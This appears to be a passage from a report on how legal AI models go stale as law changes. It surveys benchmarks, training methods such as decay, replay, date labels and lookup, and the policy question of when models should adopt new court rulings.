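| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
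| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on the oldest decisions scored 20.3 points lower on the newest cases than on the old ones. The model trained on the newest decisions also did better on the old cases than on cases from its own period.

Ovcharov attributes this to legal language being additive. Legislatures add new statutes and procedures but rarely abolish all the old ones, and courts keep citing the old law. A model trained on recent judgments therefore learns both old and new rules, whereas a model trained on judgments from 2010 can't learn about martial law. Performance on dismissals fell the most, by 21.8 points, possibly because wartime law created new grounds for dismissing a claim. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these can't explain much here because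 the decisions are civil and commercial.

The 20-point fall exaggerates staleness, because the newest cases are harder even for a model trained on their own period. A better measure compares two models on the same new cases:

staleness loss = score of the model trained on new cases − score of the model trained on old cases

For XLM-R Base this is 60.3 − 46.9, or 13.4 points. The other 6.9 points of the fall reflect harder cases. On the oldest cases, the model trained on the newest decisions had no loss. Its 2-point lead there means little because Ovcharov's repeated runs of the same comparison differ by up to about 3 points.

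The difference between the two directions is smaller with a simpler method. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, used a classifier that only weighs how often words and word pairs appear. When trained on the oldest period, it got 86.5% of the oldest cases right and 58.6% of the newest. When trained on the newest period, it got 79.5% of the oldest cases right and 69.3% of the newest. The staleness loss was therefore 10.7 points from old to new (69.3 minus 58.6) and 7.0 points from new to old (86.5 minus 79.5).

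Two large general models with no training on this task also did 22 and 29 points worse on the newest cases than on the oldest. The newest cases are probably just harder, though the models may instead have learned less about wartime law.

These results are good evidence that old judgments make poor training data for new disputes, but weak evidence about how quickly a current AI assistant would go stale. XLM-R Base is very small by today's standards and could read at most a few hundred words of each case. A war also changes the law, the courts and the kinds of disputes that arise much faster than usual.

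### Recognising an overruling

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* uses 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions for a narrower test. Each model received the full overruling opinion, typically more than 17,000 words long, and had to name every case the opinion overruled.

| Model | 1810–1881 | 1882–1953 | 1954–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |

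The models did worse on older opinions, perhaps because of unfamiliar language and citation styles. GPT-5 scored 35% on opinions from the earliest period, but that is only six correct answers out of 17, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

When the question named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. Both models always rejected the reverse claim, that the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

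The opinion was in the prompt, so these errors are failures of reading and don't show that a model's memory was out of date. They matter to a developer who wants a model to fill in each label's later history, because a missed overruling would leave an expired label in the training data. The models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but a developer should still check a sample against a citator.

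### Old rules given with confidence

An amendment can be several years old and still have little effect on a model's answers. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). Ten concerned a 2018 amendment to the law on specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but since the amendment they normally have to.

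| System | 2018 amendment | Range over the other five groups |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 of 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Perplexity | 6 of 10 | 7 to 9 |
| Meta AI | 5 of 10 | 6 to 8 |

Each system did worst on the amendment, but by just one case compared with its next-worst group, so the result is only suggestive. By the sample-size formula used for the economic loss rule, a test with two groups of ten can reliably detect a drop from 80% only if the score falls to about 27% or lower.

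The confidence ratings are more worrying. John and colleagues asked each system to rate its certainty from 1 to 10. Across the 60 cases, the systems gave ratings of at least 9 to all 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers, 9 of Perplexity's 14 and 4 of ChatGPT's 7. The researchers had told the systems to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have encouraged overconfidence. Even so, a developer can't rely on a model to report low confidence when its knowledge of the law is out of date.

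John and colleagues suggest that judgments from before the amendment dominate the answers because they far outnumber later ones, much as thirty old comparisons can outweigh ten new ones in a reward model. They say their test can't establish this. They also didn't ask the systems separately what the amendment provides, so some errors may come from ignorance of the new rule.

One of the ten cases had no settled answer. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10. Tests in areas like this need to accept "unsettled" as a correct answer.

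### Knowing the rule and choosing the right version

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, designed questions about German statutes so that the answer depends on the date. A language model generated 697 questions, and reviewers with legal training kept 312. They rejected many because the amendment to the statute was only editorial or because the old and new versions led to the same result.

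In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 would probably get this wrong. Other questions depend on the older law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available. The order is unlawful because officers did not gain the power to order such samples themselves until that August.

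The reviewers' 115 questions about recent amendments covered changes made after the tested models' training data ended. Without access to documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for the outcome on 40% of the questions but never got full marks for the reasoning. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so some of the outcomes were probably correct by chance. When a search system supplied the version of the statute in force on the relevant date, the share with full marks rose to about 83% for outcomes and between 46% and 50% for reasoning. This is the clearest evidence of models failing because a change was missing from their training data, but it may overstate the failure because the prompt told the models to rely only on supplied legal texts even when there were none.

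Newer models also struggled with questions that needed older law. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.2 got full marks for choosing the right version of the law on 35% of the 113 questions about a single older provision, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 15%. Searching the web was less reliable than searching dated statutes, and it scored about 20 points higher for recent events than for older ones.

These results don't reveal whether the models had forgotten the old law or had failed to see that it applied. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, separate the two. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Half of the judgments still applied the older statutes, usually because the events had happened before 2021. The score is strict:

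score = provisions cited in the right version / provisions cited by the court or the model

If the court cites three articles of the old Contract Law and the model cites the matching articles of the Civil Code, the model scores 0 out of 3, even though it found the right topics. All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law.

Yet when given a single provision, the same models correctly classified it as old or new 88% to 100% of the time. They also answered more than 80% of questions about which law applies when. A hint about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from under 0.03 to about 0.1. The models seem to recognize that there are two versions and use the newer one by default, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem.

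The practical harm is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The Civil Code kept some older rules with little change, and NitiBench+ found no loss from reading a new version that differs only in wording. The similarity between versions may also explain why the newest Ukrainian models did well on old cases. They only had to predict who won, and a model can often do that with the wrong version of the law.

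The form of the question also matters, because a yes-or-no question can make a model look better informed than it is. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and the best model answered correctly only about 61% of the time. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force, the best score was 93%, but guessing would score about 50%.

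### The missing test

Nearly all of this evidence concerns statutes. The Thai, Chinese and German studies test amendments and repeals, and the Indian audit mainly tests one amendment. In the Ukrainian data, changes in statutes, court practice and the mix of disputes can't be separated. Only the overruling benchmark is devoted to precedent, and it gives the model the opinion that contains the answer.

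The results may not carry over to precedent. A new statute usually governs only later events, so the date of the events decides which version applies. But when an American court overrules a precedent, it normally applies the new rule to every case still open, including those about earlier events. A model that has learned to choose the law by the date of the events would make mistakes in those cases.

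None of these studies tests a general AI assistant trained to prefer the answers courts gave. The Ukrainian models were trained on judgments but could only choose among three outcomes. The commercial assistants in the other studies can discuss any legal question, but the researchers tested them without further training. Nobody has yet shown how quickly an assistant trained on judgments goes stale, or whether the information it has about later law would protect it.

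### A test for a law-trained model

A better test uses pairs of questions with the same facts but different dates. For example, a tenant could email his objection in December 2024 in one question and in February 2025 in the other. The developer also asks the model what form the law has required since January 2025, but does so in a separate conversation because the question could act as a hint.

| Answer for December 2024 | Answer for February 2025 | States the new rule when asked | Likely diagnosis |
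|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Valid | Yes | Right on both dates |
| Invalid | Invalid | No | Doesn't know the change |
| Invalid | Invalid | Yes | Knows the change but applies the old rule |
| Valid | Valid | Yes | Applies the new rule to an old case |
| Valid | Invalid | Either | Guessing or confused about the dates |

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignores dates would get half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, and a model that guesses at random would get a quarter of the pairs. The set should also include some legal changes that turn "valid" into "invalid", so that a model can't gain by favouring one answer. Marking the reasoning and the version of the law separately would catch right answers with wrong reasons.

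The developer also needs pairs in which the date changes but the rule stays the same. These show whether a model switches its answer whenever it sees a new date, and how well it handles law in general. If a model gets 85% of these pairs right but only 75% of the pairs on changed rules, the 10-point gap estimates how much accuracy it loses because the law changed. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 250 pairs of each kind. Combining both kinds into a single score would hide the gap in any area of law where most rules had stayed the same.

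When a doctrine switches back and forth, a test for staleness needs questions about more than two dates. The labor board's rule on graduate teaching assistants, for example, was the same in 2003 as it is today, but the opposite in 2010. A model trained only on decisions from before 2004 would give the right answer for today by accident, and only the question about 2010 would show that it is out of date.

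To measure how fast staleness grows, the developer can train one copy of the model on judgments up to, say, 2018 and another on the same number of judgments up to 2025. The developer tests both copies on the same set of later decisions, and the difference between their scores is the staleness loss. Repeating this with earlier cut-off dates gives the loss for each year of age. Appeals in the same dispute should all go in either the training data or the test, because otherwise a model could recognise the facts.

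The underlying language model can spoil this comparison. If its original training data included *Loper Bright*, a copy refined only on judgments from before 2024 may still give the current answer. The test decisions should therefore be newer than all of the model's training data, so the developer has to keep collecting them.

Each test answer needs the same record as a training label, and the developer should check the answers about current law before every run. An answer tied to a past date can stay unchanged unless a later court finds that the law on that date was different.

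## Training on judgments of different ages

After measuring how much accuracy a model loses to legal change, a developer can try to reduce the loss by treating older judgments differently in training. A developer can combine the six main methods. The table shows what each one does with a 2015 label that records the *Chevron* rule of deference to federal agencies, which is no longer law.

| Method | Treatment of the 2015 label |
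|---|---|
| Pooled data set | It counts as much as a label from 2026 |
| Sliding window | The developer drops it once it reaches a set age, such as five years |
| Decay | It counts for a little less each month |
| Date labels | It keeps its full weight, but the prompt includes the year 2015 |
| Chronological training | The model trains on it before it trains on newer labels |
| Lookup | It stays in the training data, but the model reads the current rule before answering |

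### Making old judgments count for less

Decay multiplies each example's weight by a factor g, slightly below 1, for every month of its age. In the earlier *Chevron* example, thirty old comparisons outweighed ten newer ones. Suppose the old ones are 60 months old and the newer ones 12. If g is 0.95, the old group has a total weight of 30 × 0.046, or 1.4, and the newer group has 10 × 0.54, or 5.4, so the reward model gives the current answer a probability of 80%. If g is 0.99, the weights are 16.4 and 8.9, and the discarded answer still has a probability of 65%.

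*Right Now, Wrong Then* adds decay to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it than it was at the start. If π is the model's current probability of giving an answer and π_ref is the starting model's, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is:

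h = τ · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

The constant τ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss for a comparison that is m months old is then:

loss = −g^m · log[1 / (1 + e^(−h))]

The part in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry formula with h as the difference in scores. If g is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If g is 0.95, a five-year-old comparison changes the model about 5% as much as a new one with the same h.

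The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about regret, the gap in average reward between the best possible model for today's preferences and the one that training produces. If d is the number of features the model uses, B is a cap on the total amount of drift and n is the number of comparisons, regret grows no faster than:

d · √B / n^(1/4)

The model gets closer to the best one as data accumulates, but slowly. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons, while methods for a fixed target typically need four times as many. The proof covers only a simplified class of models and assumes the developer knows B and has a steady supply of data from every period.

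The guarantee is of little use for a doctrine that keeps reversing. Each reversal adds to B, so B and n both grow in proportion to time. The bound then grows without limit, like n^(1/4).

The experiments simulated changes in preferences. In the simplest, preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the period, shifted gradually during the second and then stayed fixed again. Decay and a sliding window both clearly beat ordinary DPO. The window was about as accurate as decay but needed more training steps, even when its length exactly matched the time since the shift ended.

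The other experiments trained the small model Llama-2-7B. One gradually replaced American answers to opinion questions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. With decay, the model picked the answer preferred at the end of the period in more than 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Another experiment switched abruptly from one reward model's labels to those of a different reward model, with g at 0.95 per time step. When the switch came at step 81 of 100, the new labels made up 20% of the data but had about 65% of the weight. Decay's lead reached 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most pairs. The two methods did about equally well when the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer, and decay did no harm when nothing changed.

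These results are good evidence that decay helps after one large change. An overruling changes nearly every label on one question but very few in a broad legal data set, so a developer should look for the benefit in questions about that rule, not in average accuracy. In one set of experiments, the researchers also used the date of the change to choose g, so that examples from before the change had less than a hundredth of the weight of new ones. A developer who knows the date of an overruling can do better by relabelling the affected comparisons, so decay is more useful for changes that nobody has noticed or dated.

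### How long a model lags behind a reversal

Suppose courts reverse a rule every P months and produce the same number of judgments each month, and the training data go back a long way. If the model cannot see the dates, then m months after a reversal the discarded rule has this share of the total weight:

g^m / (1 + g^P)

The current rule has more weight than the discarded one only after this share falls below half, which happens when:

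g^m = (1 + g^P) / 2

The table gives results for a rule that flips every five years, so P is 60 months. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted months of data that would give an estimate with the same random error. It equals (1 + g) / (1 − g).

| Monthly decay g | Months after a flip with most weight on the wrong rule | Weight on the wrong rule just after a flip | Effective sample |
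|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25.5 | 65% | 199 months |
| 0.95 | 12.6 | 96% | 39 months |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | over 99% | 19 months |

Lowering the decay factor from 0.99 to 0.95 halves the lag but cuts the effective sample by four fifths. The smaller sample makes the random error about 2.3 times as large in everything else the model learns from those judgments, including rules that never changed. Faster decay also makes the model more confident in the current rule, so it is more confidently wrong when the court changes that rule.

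A sliding window has the same trade-off. A window of W months lags by W/2 months if the window is no longer than the time between flips. A 25-month window therefore lags by about as much as decay at 0.95, but uses 25 months of data instead of an effective 39. Twenty-five months after a flip, however, the window contains no labels from the discarded rule, while decay still gives them 27% of the weight.

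Real doctrines are harder to track than this one. If courts decide no new cases on a question, decay shrinks the weights of all the old labels by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same and the model never moves toward the new rule. This could easily happen with the labor board's rule on graduate students, because unions have been avoiding new cases that might put *Columbia* at risk. Weighting by age also counts an overruling decision as one more example, although that decision changes the answer to every similar question at once.

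### Training in date order

A developer can also train the model on the oldest judgments first and work forward, hoping it will learn which way the law is moving. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) tested this in *ChronosLex* on six sets of legal documents. Four contained UK or EU legislation sorted by topic, which is weak evidence of how courts decide. The other two contained judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. From the facts of each case, a model predicted either which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court found violated or which ones the applicant alleged were violated.

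The training judgments were from 2001 to 2016, and the test judgments were from 2017 to 2019. The scores below are micro-F1, which is like the macro-F1 used in the Ukrainian tests but gives more weight to common articles than to rare ones.

| Training data | Articles the court found violated | Articles the applicant relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Older half | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| Recent half | 64.5 | 75.0 |
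| All, shuffled | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| All, in date order | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| All, in date order, repeating some older cases | 68.6 | 74.8 |

The recent half of the judgments was more useful for training than the older half, although both contained the same number of cases. But training on all the judgments gave better accuracy than training on only the recent ones. Part of the recent half's advantage may come from language rather than law, because its vocabulary was closer to that of the test cases.

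Training in date order lowered the scores on both tasks. Santosh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns the details of the most recent cases too closely. A related problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual training, divide the traditional remedies into three groups:

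- Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data. It is the most direct remedy, but the developer has to store the old examples.
- Regularization penalises changes to the parts of the model that mattered most for earlier tasks. It needs no stored examples.
- Separate modules leave the original model alone and add new parts for new material. They protect old knowledge well, but the model may be less able to use it in learning something new.

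Santosh and colleagues tried methods of all three kinds. Because a single test period might coincide with an unusual event, they also repeatedly trained on the past and tested on the following year. They report that in these tests all the methods beat both shuffled and date-ordered training on every measure and data set, but their figures show exceptions for the articles applicants relied on. One regularization method scored 46.6 on macro-F1 for these articles, compared with 47.2 for shuffled training. The gains for articles found violated were small, at around one point of micro-F1.

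Continual training usually aims to make a model remember old cases, but a model of current law also needs to stop applying some of them. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that training on preferences has to reweight old ones rather than treat them all as equally reusable. Replaying *Chevron*-era labels without dates would preserve the answer the developer wants to replace.

In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) tried to add new law to a model without overwriting the old. They froze GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and trained a small add-on module on court judgments in date order. Whenever the model's next-word prediction error jumped, the system froze the current module and continued training on a copy of it. To process a new document, the system blends the modules, giving more weight to those trained on the most similar texts.

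They used 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 EU judgments, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Method | Human rights judgments | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in date order | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| Replay of random older judgments | 2.52 | 4.77 |
| Replay favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |

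A model trained with replay that favoured recent judgments did slightly better than LexTempus, and its paragraphs agreed more closely with the facts in real judgments. But in a case about whether Lithuania had to recognise a transgender man's gender, it relied on *Cossey v. the United Kingdom* (1990), which left the matter to each state. LexTempus cited *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), in which the court had abandoned that position.

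Santosh and Vuong conclude that replay can reinforce overruled law by mixing cases from different periods. The example is a useful warning that a model can predict legal text well and still cite the wrong precedent, but it is one of only two they discuss. The Lithuanian judgment also dates from 2007, within the period the training data cover, so the models may have seen the answer. LexTempus chooses its modules by similarity, not date, so its design does not ensure that it follows the newest rule.

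### Forgetting only what has changed

Decay and sliding windows treat all old examples alike, although most legal changes are partial. A five-year window would drop the expired *Chevron* label on deference, but also the *Chevron* label on the Clean Air Act, which is still correct.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, designed a more selective method for a different problem, choosing which of several AI-written answers to show a user whose tastes may change. A small model predicts the user's rating for each answer and keeps track of how uncertain it is about different features, such as length or formality. PEARL also keeps a running average of its errors for each user:

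new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the average is 0.10 and the latest error is 0.50, the new average is 0.38. Because the latest error is larger than the old average, PEARL raises its uncertainty estimate for the features of the answer that produced the error and keeps it low for the rest. It then tries more answers for that user until its predictions improve. In theory, if preferences change along 5 of the model's 128 dimensions, forgetting uniformly creates about 25 times as much uncertainty as forgetting selectively.

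Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings that about 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. They simulated a change in taste by reversing some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite answers became their lowest rated. The scores are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | No change | Half of users reversed | Three quarters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
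| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| Model never updated | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Updated model, always picks the highest prediction | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |

The model that never updated did worse than random choice when most users had changed their minds. The best sliding-window method scored 0.560 when half of the users had changed their minds, well below the ordinary updated model's score.

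The implications for court decisions are less clear. The experiment reversed all of a user's ratings at once, so it mainly shows that PEARL can detect which users have changed, rather than which of their preferences have. PEARL forgets selectively only in its estimates of uncertainty, and still retrains its predictions on the 2,000 most recent ratings. Its lead built up over ten passes through the same interactions, and was not statistically significant after one pass with half the users reversed. Most importantly, PEARL learns by trying something and seeing the user's rating, but a developer can't ask a court to decide a case to resolve a model's uncertainty.

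Selective forgetting still applies. If each label's record includes its later history, a developer can find the labels that depend on an overruled rule and correct or remove them without changing the rest. This should work better than any statistical method when the record is accurate, although none of these studies tests it.

### Giving the model the date

Including a date in the prompt lets a model learn that the answer to a legal question was yes in 2015 and no in 2025 without treating the two answers as a contradiction. The developer can then ask about today's law or the law in an earlier year. For a rule that has changed back and forth, like the labor board's, the old labels stay useful because each one is correct for its own period.

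In the only direct test of this in preference training, *Right Now, Wrong Then* added the time step to each prompt in the experiment on national opinions, and the model did not do meaningfully better than with ordinary DPO. The time steps were arbitrary numbers from 1 to 100. A real date might help more, since a language model already associates "2015" with events and laws of that year, but this is a guess.

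Even a model that uses dates well has to extrapolate to current law, because today is later than every date in its training data. The day after a court overruled a precedent, the model would still give the old rule.

Another approach is to keep the periods separate within one system. For *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a set of language models from scratch, each on a different two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the others. This prevents the system from applying a new rule to an old case. It does less to prevent it from applying an old rule to a current case, because the models trained before the rule changed are all still switched on.

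### Looking up the law

Lookup reduces the lag after a reversal to the time it takes someone to update a database. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, combined it with training on dated questions. Their database contains every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes, and each article has a start and end date. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the query and extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms.
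2. The system removes every version that was not in force at the relevant time.
3. It ranks the remaining articles in three ways: by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning and by a standard word-matching formula.
4. It combines the rankings, with keywords counting most, and returns the text with its dates.

Filtering by date comes before ranking because two versions of an article often differ by only a few words, and a search for similar text could easily return the wrong one.

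Fan and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to use this database along with ordinary web search. Of the 3,584 training questions, 2,104 mentioned a specific year. In most tasks the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In one task, the model had to give the text of an article as it stood in a given year, and it received the reward only if its answer matched the original almost exactly. Search systems without this training rarely included a date in their queries.

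The trained model beat the comparison systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on temporal consistency, and other research systems and specialised legal models by 12.9% to 29.8% overall. This is strong evidence for combining dated training with dated lookup on statutes, but the main comparison does not show how much each contributed. The German tests by Prior and colleagues support the same conclusion. They also criticise ChronosLex and LexTempus for adapting only after a new law has appeared in their training data, which can be too late when a statute takes effect overnight.

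A database of precedents is harder to build because the developer has to get each precedent's end date from a citator, whereas a statute's end date appears in the amending law. The filter also has to use the right date, which is usually when the events in the case happened for a statute and when the court decides the case for an American precedent.

The model can also give too much weight to recent documents it finds. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models ranked passages for relevance. Adding a false recent date to an otherwise unchanged passage moved it up the ranking. A system that searches first and considers dates later may therefore favour a recent case from the wrong court over an older one that still binds.

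### What lookup cannot fix

Looking up the law changes what a model reads but not the preferences it learned in training. *Controllable AI* argues for correcting models while they run, partly because retraining is the slowest form of feedback and can't prepare a model for every situation. Lookup is a simple correction of this kind. It works best when the retrieved text settles the question, such as whether a tenant may object by email.

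Many legal rules leave more room for judgment. A model rewarded for years for accepting agencies' readings of statutes might now retrieve *Loper Bright* and correctly state that judges must use their independent judgment, but still decide in every close case that the agency's reading is the best one. Its results would then still follow the old rule.

Looking up the law also depends on the model recognising a legal question. An assistant recommending an investment may never search for the law on disclosing a commission. If it learned from outdated judgments that silence was acceptable, it will not disclose the commission.

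Some evidence suggests that a reminder does not always change a model's default. In the Chinese tests of old and new civil law, a hint about timing did little to raise Claude Opus 4.6's score on older cases. But the hint did not include the text of the right law, and the German and Thai tests show that models often do better when they have it. It is still unclear how far looking up the law can override a disposition learned from judgments.

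A developer could measure this by training one copy of a model on older judgments and another on newer ones, then giving both the same current law and the same close cases. Any consistent difference between their answers would come from training. If the difference is large, the developer has to retrain with corrected labels, preferably starting from a copy that never learned the old ones. The starting copy is especially important with DPO, which limits how far the model can move from it. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, the starting model had already trained on the preferred answers from the whole period without any decay, so a developer using the same setup should correct the labels used at that stage too.

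### Matching the method to the doctrine

No single method suits every area of law. The table matches each pattern of legal change to a method and separates what researchers have tested from what is inferred from the theory and related experiments.

| How the law is moving | Suggested method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | Keep all the judgments, with slow decay or replay | Partly tested on human rights judgments, without separating settled doctrines from others |
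| One change with a known date | Relabel the affected examples and keep the rest | Inferred |
| Cycling | Put a date on every label and look up the current rule | Lookup tested on statutes, inferred for precedent; dates alone failed in a simulation |
| Captured | Correct for the cases that settle, then check against an outside source | Inferred |

Slow decay suits a converging doctrine because old and new judgments mostly agree, and more data reduces random error. But the doctrine may later change direction, as the economic loss rule did after 25 years. If a long-settled rule changes permanently, the new rule takes 69 months to receive most of the weight at a monthly decay factor of 0.99, compared with 13.5 months at 0.95. A developer who uses slow decay should therefore keep checking the area for new exceptions and dissents, and relabel the affected examples as soon as a court announces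 a change.

When a doctrine cycles between rules, a model trained with more weight on recent judgments always lags somewhat behind each change, and the older labels it discounts may become correct again. If the labels are dated and the model looks up the current rule in a database, the developer can keep the old labels and add one entry when the rule changes. For the labor board's rule on teaching assistants, the database would have three entries since 2000, the last still open. If the board overrules *Columbia*, the developer can close that entry and open a new one the same day.

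Neither favoring recent judgments nor looking up the current law helps with capture. In the settlement example, the firm won 83% of judgments at first and 88% later. Favoring recent judgments would move the model from the first figure toward the second, while pooling all the judgments would leave it between the two. Both figures overstate how often the law is on the firm's side. Looking up the law would accurately return the rule the firm had helped to create.

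Reweighting can correct part of the error. Counting each of the 8 customer wins from the later period five times, to make up for the settlements, gives 60 wins for the firm and 40 for customers, so the model learns that the firm would win 60% of all disputes. That is correct under current law, but higher than the 50% from before the firm's settlements influenced the judges. To tell whether this shift came from the firm's choice of cases, the developer needs evidence beyond the judgments, such as settlement records or rulings on similar disputes from a jurisdiction where the firm does little business.

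## Deciding which legal changes a model should adopt, and when

A developer who can retrain a model still has to decide which legal changes the model should learn. Kolt and colleagues see adaptability as one advantage of using law as an alignment target, because legislatures and courts keep revising the law and so the target updates "automatically". But they add that developers will have to keep updating the legal texts they use to improve a model and the tests they use to check it.

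When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, the ruling did not change any existing model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Someone at each company had to notice the ruling, decide whether it mattered and choose how to act on it, for example by retraining the model or by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. Kolt and colleagues point out that retraining can cost far more than changing a system prompt, and that few people outside a company can alter the training of its best models. A court ruling therefore reaches a model only if its developer privately decides to act on it.

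### What a ruling can change

A ruling can affect what a model says the law is, what it agrees to help with, and what it treats as right. *Dobbs* changed the answer to "Does the US Constitution protect a right to abortion?" from yes to no on 24 June 2022. It left the states to decide whether abortion is legal, so what an assistant can lawfully help a clinic do now depends on where the clinic is. It did not settle whether abortion is wrong. A reward based only on agreement with the latest decision could change a model's answer about the law, its willingness to help clinics, and its moral view of abortion all at once.

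Hardly anyone would want a model to misstate current law, but people disagree about whether its conduct and values should change when the law does. Two reversals help test the main positions. Most people now think *Brown v. Board of Education* was overdue, but it had powerful opponents at the time, and about a hundred members of Congress signed a declaration against it in 1956. Many Americans think *Dobbs* was unjust, while many others think it corrected an old mistake. When a reversal has just happened, a developer can't count on knowing which kind it is.

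### Following the law at once

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for adopting legal changes promptly. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone, to refuse to break important laws even when the user tells them to. The usual alternative is for the developer to choose the ethical limits. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Like Kolt and colleagues, O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate source of limits, though they don't want it to be the only source.

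The same argument applies to timing, because a company that adopted *Brown* immediately but delayed *Dobbs* would be choosing between courts' decisions according to its own values. Delay can also hurt users. After *Dobbs*, abortion bans took effect within days in some states, and a doctor there who relied on an assistant's outdated answer could have faced prosecution. Under this policy, a model would have stopped treating segregated schools as lawful in May 1954, years before many officials did. It would also have begun refusing to help with abortions wherever a state banned them, which opponents of *Dobbs* would regard as helping to enforce an unjust law.

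If models adopt new rulings quickly, individual judges gain a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing how every law-following agent reads a statute. Even an honest judge's unusual views would then affect far more than the case being decided. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

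Following a ruling everywhere at once can also make it stricter than anyone intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They cite research on what would happen if software monitored every website's compliance with European data protection law. Rules that officials rarely enforce could have serious consequences that legislators did not plan for.

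Where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict what a court would decide. US federal courts already do this when they must apply state law on a question the state's highest court hasn't settled. The agent would have to ignore some routes to a favourable result, such as bribing the judge. Prediction is also little help with rules that never come before a court.

Prediction could also lead a model to adopt changes that haven't happened. In August 2026, a model might reasonably have predicted that the labor board would overrule *Columbia*, but the decision was still in force in December. The Supreme Court tells lower courts to follow its precedents until it overrules them itself, even if later cases have undermined them. A model should likewise follow a precedent until it is overruled, and use prediction only for open questions.

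### Waiting for a change to settle

The case for waiting is that some rulings don't last. India's Supreme Court issued a judgment on specific performance in 2022 and recalled it about two years later. A developer who had trained a model on it immediately would have had to undo that training.

The labor board's changing rule on graduate teaching assistants shows the drawback of waiting. Suppose a developer adopts a new rule only after it has stood for five years. The developer would have skipped the 2000 rule, which lasted less than four years, and adopted the 2016 rule in 2021. The model would have changed its answer once instead of three times, but it would have been wrong about the law in force for nearly nine of the 26 years since 2000. Even a short-lived rule binds people while it lasts, so waiting can't make a model more accurate about current law. A five-year wait after *Dobbs* would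 still be running in December 2026.

Waiting for people to accept a ruling is worse, because its opponents can then delay the update by resisting. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 2% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. A developer who waited for compliance would have kept "separate but equal" in the model throughout that decade.

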